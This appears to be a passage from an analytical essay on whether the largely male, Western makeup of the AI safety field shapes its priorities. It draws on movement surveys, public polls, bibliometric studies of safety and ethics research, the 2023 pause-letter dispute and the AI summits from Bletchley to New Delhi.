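All these surveys depended on people choosing to respond. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents through posts on LessWrong, and promised $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. A researcher who dislikes LessWrong was unlikely to see the request. The organisers of the effective altruism survey suspect that less involved members are less likely to answer it. Around 40% fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022, so a change between those years may only reflect who stopped responding.

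The groups also overlap. An effective altruist who studies alignment and reads Astral Codex Ten could appear in three rows of the table. Three surveys that each find a mostly male group are therefore weaker confirmation than surveys of three separate populations would be.

The way a survey recruits respondents can greatly change the gender makeup of its sample. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of the AI community, had 482 women and 239 men among its respondents, while the sample in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) was about 66% male. The first survey doesn't show that most AI researchers are women. Similarly, a ten-point difference between two opt-in samples may reflect who received the link more than a difference between the fields.

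### Does background predict priorities inside the movement?

In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss examined how about 3,000 effective altruists rated different causes in 2022. For each person, they subtracted a score for "neartermist" causes, such as global poverty and mental health, from a score for longtermist causes, such as AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security. They then used regression to estimate how strongly each trait was associated with this difference, holding the other measured traits fixed. Men, white people and younger people leaned further towards longtermist causes, though the link with being white was slight. Involvement in the movement, which the survey calls engagement, had the strongest link.

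This is evidence for the critics' second claim, that background affects which dangers people notice. It is limited because a preference for longtermist causes could come from worry about pandemics rather than AI. But the differences appeared even among people who had already joined, where one might expect shared beliefs to have reduced them.

The 2024 results showed a weaker link between background and priorities. This time respondents divided a notional budget between types of cause. On average they gave about 35% to longtermist causes and 37% to near-term causes that help people, with most of the rest going to animals. Engagement was again a notable predictor, with highly engaged people giving 38.9% to longtermist causes and less engaged people giving 29.7%. Being a man was only marginally associated with a larger longtermist share, and ethnicity was not substantially associated with it.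 Because the question had changed, this doesn't prove that the link with background faded between 2022 and 2024. Women and non-binary people still gave higher priority to climate change and mental health than men did.

The link between engagement and concern about AI has two possible explanations. People may absorb the movement's priorities as they become more involved, which would support what critics say about networks. Or people who already fear AI may have more reason to get involved. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

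Field (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a study of 111 AI experts, most of them outside AI safety. Those who knew of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a modest correlation of −0.23. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment and a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. This counts a little against the idea that exposure creates the worry, although a few minutes of reading is much weaker exposure than years among people who share a view.

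How much would a more balanced movement change its average opinion? Leaving aside the 5% or so who chose another gender, 72.3% of the 2024 respondents were men. Suppose that men gave longtermist causes 10 percentage points more of the budget than women did. This gap is invented for the example, and is slightly larger than the real one between more and less engaged people. Reweighting the sample to half men and half women moves the average by the excess share of men multiplied by the gap:

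(0.723 − 0.5) × 10 = 2.2 percentage points

Balancing the sexes among the movement's existing members would lower the longtermist share from about 35% to about 33%. In a field with nine men to every woman, the same gap between men and women would move the average by 4 points, and a 25-point gap would move it by 10. So unless men and women in the movement disagree far more than the 2024 results suggest, balancing the sexes would change the movement's overall priorities little.

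Average levels of concern can hide disagreement about what to do about a danger or what to study, though. Berg and colleagues found that women in alignment were slightly less inclined to see the problem as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also more likely to want other disciplines involved, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science or physics. Men outnumbered women 9 to 1 in the sample, so these findings rest on about a dozen women. But there was a similar pattern in a larger group. Among 719 people who applied to MATS in 2024, women were relatively more interested in AI governance and cooperative AI, and men in working out the internal mechanisms of models.

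A more serious flaw in the reweighting is that it includes only people who joined the field. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women hear the argument for worrying about AI. It persuades 100 of the men and 50 of the women, all of whom enter the field. A survey of those 150 people would find that all of them are worried and that sex predicts nothing, even though men were twice as likely to be persuaded. Now suppose the argument persuades 100 men and 100 women, but half the women stay away because of the sort of conduct that TIME reported. The field would again contain 100 men and 50 women, all worried. Background affects who is worried in the first case but only who is welcome in the second, and telling the two apart requires asking people who never joined.

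### What people outside the movement worry about

Unease about AI is now common in the United States. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about two-thirds thought it was advancing too fast. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect harm.

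Safety researchers can't claim all of this as support, because people had many reasons for it. About seven in ten thought AI would make their personal information less secure, a worry closer to the traditional concerns of AI ethics.

Women seem somewhat more worried than men in general, but the pattern depends on the danger. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) gives the proportion of women among people who hold each view:

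| View | People holding it | Women among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic about AI's effect on society | 1,944 | 46.2% |
| AI is a big risk to society | 232 | 54.5% |
| Names terrorism as a risk | 965 | 55.5% |
| Names job displacement as a risk | 1,864 | 54.0% |
| Names loss of human agency as a risk | 1,400 | 50.5% |
| Names bias as a risk | 676 | 45.8% |

If exposure to discrimination makes people notice it, as the demographic critique assumes, women should be prominent among those who name bias, yet men outnumber them in the bottom row. Familiarity with AI may explain this, since algorithmic bias is a fairly technical idea and women were only 43.3% of the people who said they could explain AI in detail. Evidence from specialists fits the critique better. O'Donovan and colleagues found that almost all AI researchers wanted regulators to consider how AI affects different groups,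 and that women felt this significantly more strongly than men.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a poll that July, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates a year later. The polls are too different for an exact comparison, but they hardly suggest that extinction is mainly an elite concern. Astral Codex Ten readers fit the critics' view even less well. They are the most male and the whitest group in the first table, yet only 43% said they were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI.

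The national figure of 70% can't settle the question of race, because Black and white voters could still differ widely in how many agree or in what else they fear more. Evidence about country is mixed. When AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, those who had been undergraduates in North America gave significantly higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome than those who had studied in Europe or Asia. That fits the critics' view that the fear is regional. But O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue. Among effective altruists in 2024, respondents in the United States were similar to those in most other countries, although those in India and the Philippines differed considerably from the general pattern.

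AI researchers as a group are also less worried about AI than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found that 17% of AI researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI that has experiences of its own, compared with 41% of US adults. Belonging to a largely male, highly educated technical profession is evidently not enough to make people alarmed about AI.

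### Sharing a worry and ranking it first

Safety researchers answer the demographic critique by saying that concern about catastrophe extends far beyond their own circle. They can point to the 70% of voters and to the later AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, roughly 40% of whom, according to Field, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. This evidence is a good reply to the claim that only a Silicon Valley clique takes the danger seriously, but it does little to answer the complaint about priorities, because agreeing with the 2023 statement didn't require anyone to give up another priority. A voter can endorse it and still want the government to deal with fraud or job losses first.

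O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into topics. Only 3% concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. The most common topic was malicious use (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

They present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. It does show that few AI researchers in 2024 would have put extinction first, and their question avoided the leading wording they criticise in the AI Impacts survey. But only 4.5% put bias first, so AI ethicists can't claim the profession's backing for their central concern either. Malicious use, the most common answer, falls partly within AI safety. The answers are also more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

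Field's survey shows that agreeing a risk deserves concern is only loosely connected to prioritizing it, even within one person. Before they read anything, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

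## Whether a narrow field narrows the research and policy agenda

What a field's members publish is a better guide to its agenda than the worries they share, because people can share a worry without working on it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined 69,290 papers to see where racial harm fits into AI safety research. They start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. They suspect that AI safety researchers do the same when deciding whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias.

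### What safety researchers publish

The papers come from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. A language model classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second model then checked the papers in the ethics and safety groups and dropped those that mentioned ethics or safety only in passing, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each remaining paper, it recorded the methods, the evidence, any harm to people that the paper mentioned and how the paper treated race.

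Silva and Oduro set out three expectations, along with the results that would refute them.

| Expectation | What would refute it | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety researchers publish | It grows at mainstream conferences alongside safety | 55% of 254 race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all papers |
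| Safety researchers rely on tests of models | They use evidence from people, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do | 1.1% of safety papers used data from participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers |
| Authors describe racial harm as bias | They describe it as a safety problem | 3 of the 254 papers used safety terms |

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics research. Only 11.3% of safety papers mentioned harm to people, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a label in a dataset, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

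The most worrying cases are safety measures that themselves cause racial harm. Several papers found that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training work badly for some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. These papers present this as an ethics problem, so someone who builds such filters and reads only safety research could easily miss them.

The headline counts are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They took a narrow definition from AI companies' own safety policies, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They classified a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They concede that the separation of race from safety is therefore "partly true by construction", but offer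 three measures that they say don't depend on the label: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary authors use for racial harm, and where they publish. Vocabulary and choice of conference do help answer the objection, but the count of safety papers that mention race doesn't, because Silva and Oduro had already classified most papers on bias as ethics.

Another problem with the 11.3% figure is that an abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing AI from causing human extinction could score zero. But ethics papers score highly almost automatically, because Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms to people and groups.

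A fairer test uses only the 91 safety papers that evaluate models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour, since the definition of this category includes biased outputs. About 6% of ethics papers focus on race. At that rate, about five of the 91 would too, but none do. The sample is small, but this result is more informative than the zero out of 2,182.

Silva and Oduro also read only titles and abstracts, so they would miss a paper that tested a filter on several dialects but reported the results only in the body. Because they coded race only in ethics and safety papers, they can't show that safety researchers neglect it more than other machine learning researchers do. Birhane's values study gives some reason to think that the neglect extends across machine learning.

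Catastrophic risk is nearly missing from these papers too. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about scheming and deception, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or ways to control AI systems that may resist control. Silva and Oduro find this surprising because people justify the field by pointing to catastrophic risk. The number is probably low partly because they left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work. It may also be low because researchers who fear loss of control often study the inner workings of models and write their abstracts about those. But if an abstract can leave out the fear that motivated the work, then an abstract that doesn't mention race is also weak evidence that its author doesn't care about race.

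Like Birhane's team, Silva and Oduro did not record authors' backgrounds, so they can't link the pattern to who works in the field. Conference reviewers could also produce the pattern, because a researcher who has studied racial harm, whatever their background, has good reason to send the paper to an ethics conference where reviewers know the subject.

### Two fields that rarely meet

The division between the fields became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. To support its claim that AI poses "profound risks", the institute cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina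 McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models.

All four objected. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

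The two sides asked for many of the same things. The institute also wanted independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI and help for people hit by economic disruption. They disagreed about where the danger comes from. The Parrots authors traced harm to the people and companies that deploy AI, and feared that talk of "powerful digital minds" would distract from those people's responsibility. That fear is reasonable, although the letter also blamed the laboratories for an "out-of-control race" and said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

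Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division through co-authorship, using keywords to label the researchers who wrote 6,442 conference papers. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties fell within one camp, compared with about 50% if two camps of similar size mixed at random. However, just over half of these researchers had work that matched keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent with one another only if Roytburg and Miller excluded those who matched both or assigned each of them to a camp, so the 83.1% may well exaggerate the separation.

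They also warn that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the structure of this co-authorship network and has little to do with the split between safety and ethics.

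Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers, including preprints from safety laboratories. They had a language model score how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and combined the two fields' ideas. The model gave 95.4% of the papers low scores on both measures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score can't show whether it was deliberate. Someone who studies how noisy data affects a learning algorithm, for example, has no particular reason to discuss discrimination.

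Open hostility was rare, with 32 papers rejecting the other field's framing outright and 59 trying to bridge the two fields. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be hostile, and 75% of them never mentioned safety, while 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics. If not mentioning the other field is a sign of narrowness, ethics is at least as narrow as safety.

Both teams think the fields could work together on particular problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers on both sides doubt whether AI benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They also propose studying how one field's safeguards affect the other's concerns and who suffers when the two conflict. This research would cover the filters that fail speakers of African American English. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that tests whether a model both treats groups fairly and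 resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its restrictions. They would also like some conference tracks to require papers co-written by technical and social scientists.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a recently founded professional body, is the most visible attempt to bring AI safety and AI ethics into one institution. Roytburg and Miller praise it but observe that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that bridging the fields has drawbacks, since separate communities can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would weaken. Someone who thinks, as Gebru does, that the dominant form of AI safety is itself harmful would have little reason to want the fields to merge.

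### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Alex Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography are the real threat from AI, and that talk of extinction is hype. Critics often add that the hype distracts from these harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

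Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not tone. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

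As expected, the existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction claim depends on what happened to their ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
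| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it goes against the distraction claim. The −0.42, the only result that favours the claim, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read.

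This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. A post on LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and called the distraction claim "simply" untrue. Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution is justified, because participants could give every risk a high rating, while money and ministers' time spent on one risk can't be spent on another. Officials also hear the argument from advisers and lobbyists over months or years. All of Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with ministers having neglected discrimination because they were preparing for superintelligence. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues more broadly that resources haven't shifted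 away from present harms either, but the experiments can't confirm that.

Extinction doesn't seem to compete strongly for the public's attention anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Politicians were more receptive. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously against an editorial in Nature, notes that by late 2023 the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

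### From research to policy

AI companies' safety policies show a narrow agenda in practice. They set out which capabilities would require a company to add safeguards or stop work. Silva and Oduro report that these policies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most don't list racial discrimination as a trigger for action. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia refers risks of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee.

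The usual design is defensible because a trigger is most useful for harm that is sudden and hard to reverse, and many countries already ban discrimination and can punish it afterwards. But a court can act only if someone discovers the discrimination, and a company that never tests for it is less likely to notice it. The companies also wrote these policies themselves, without any public process, so the critics' question about who decides which risks count applies to them.

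### The summits

Governments faced the same question when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Countries including the United States, China, France and Japan attended, North Edinburgh News reported. More than 100 organisations signed an open letter, published in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). They objected that the government was letting a few companies shape the rules behind closed doors, marginalising the workers and communities AI affects most, and concentrating on speculative risks. The signatories listed in British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* include Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, so the complaint didn't come only from outsiders. Amnesty International warned against "alarmist narratives" in *Artificial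 intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) and said that states often use AI to cut costs in ways that punish marginalised people.

According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had said the guest list was short because the venue was small and only 100 people could come. That explains the number of guests, but not why companies had a better claim to the places than trade unions. The government's better argument was that it was dealing with bias and misinformation through other forums, which left this one free for the most advanced systems.

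Countries from the Global South, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were among the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions bias and privacy but is mostly about frontier AI. Scholars who study the Global South therefore tend to object more to how the risks are framed than to who was invited. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks matter but questions whether they matter most, and points to the misinformation that Kenya suffered even before large language models. It also argues that the usual discussion of immediate harms is inadequate for the Global South, a criticism that applies to AI ethics as much as to AI safety. The same article cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe, which shows that not all British politicians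 were preoccupied with extinction.

In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Marie-Therese Png, a co-author of *Decolonial AI*, proposed three roles for people from the Global South in AI governance: challenging arrangements that exclude them, contributing expertise on how risks appear locally, and offering alternative ways to govern. She also warned of a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people while the structures that harm them stay in place. By that standard, a government's signature on a declaration written elsewhere achieves little.

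The summits then moved away from the agenda the critics had attacked. In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity as themes alongside safety, though the best-known result was a set of safety commitments from 16 companies. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. About 60 countries signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. This time the safety side complained, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase protesters had used about Bletchley.

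Within 15 months, AI safety researchers had lost any control they had over the summits' agenda. It is less clear that people worried about discrimination or labour gained control of it. Governments had become much more interested in investment and in competing with one another, which can crowd out work on AI safety as well as on discrimination and labour.

The next meeting, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South. The organisers built it around "people, planet and progress", with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. This partly addresses the complaint about geography. Png's standard is harder to meet, because a national government doesn't necessarily speak for the people in its country whom AI harms. A data worker in Nairobi could have as little influence over decisions at a summit in New Delhi as British trade unions said they had at Bletchley.
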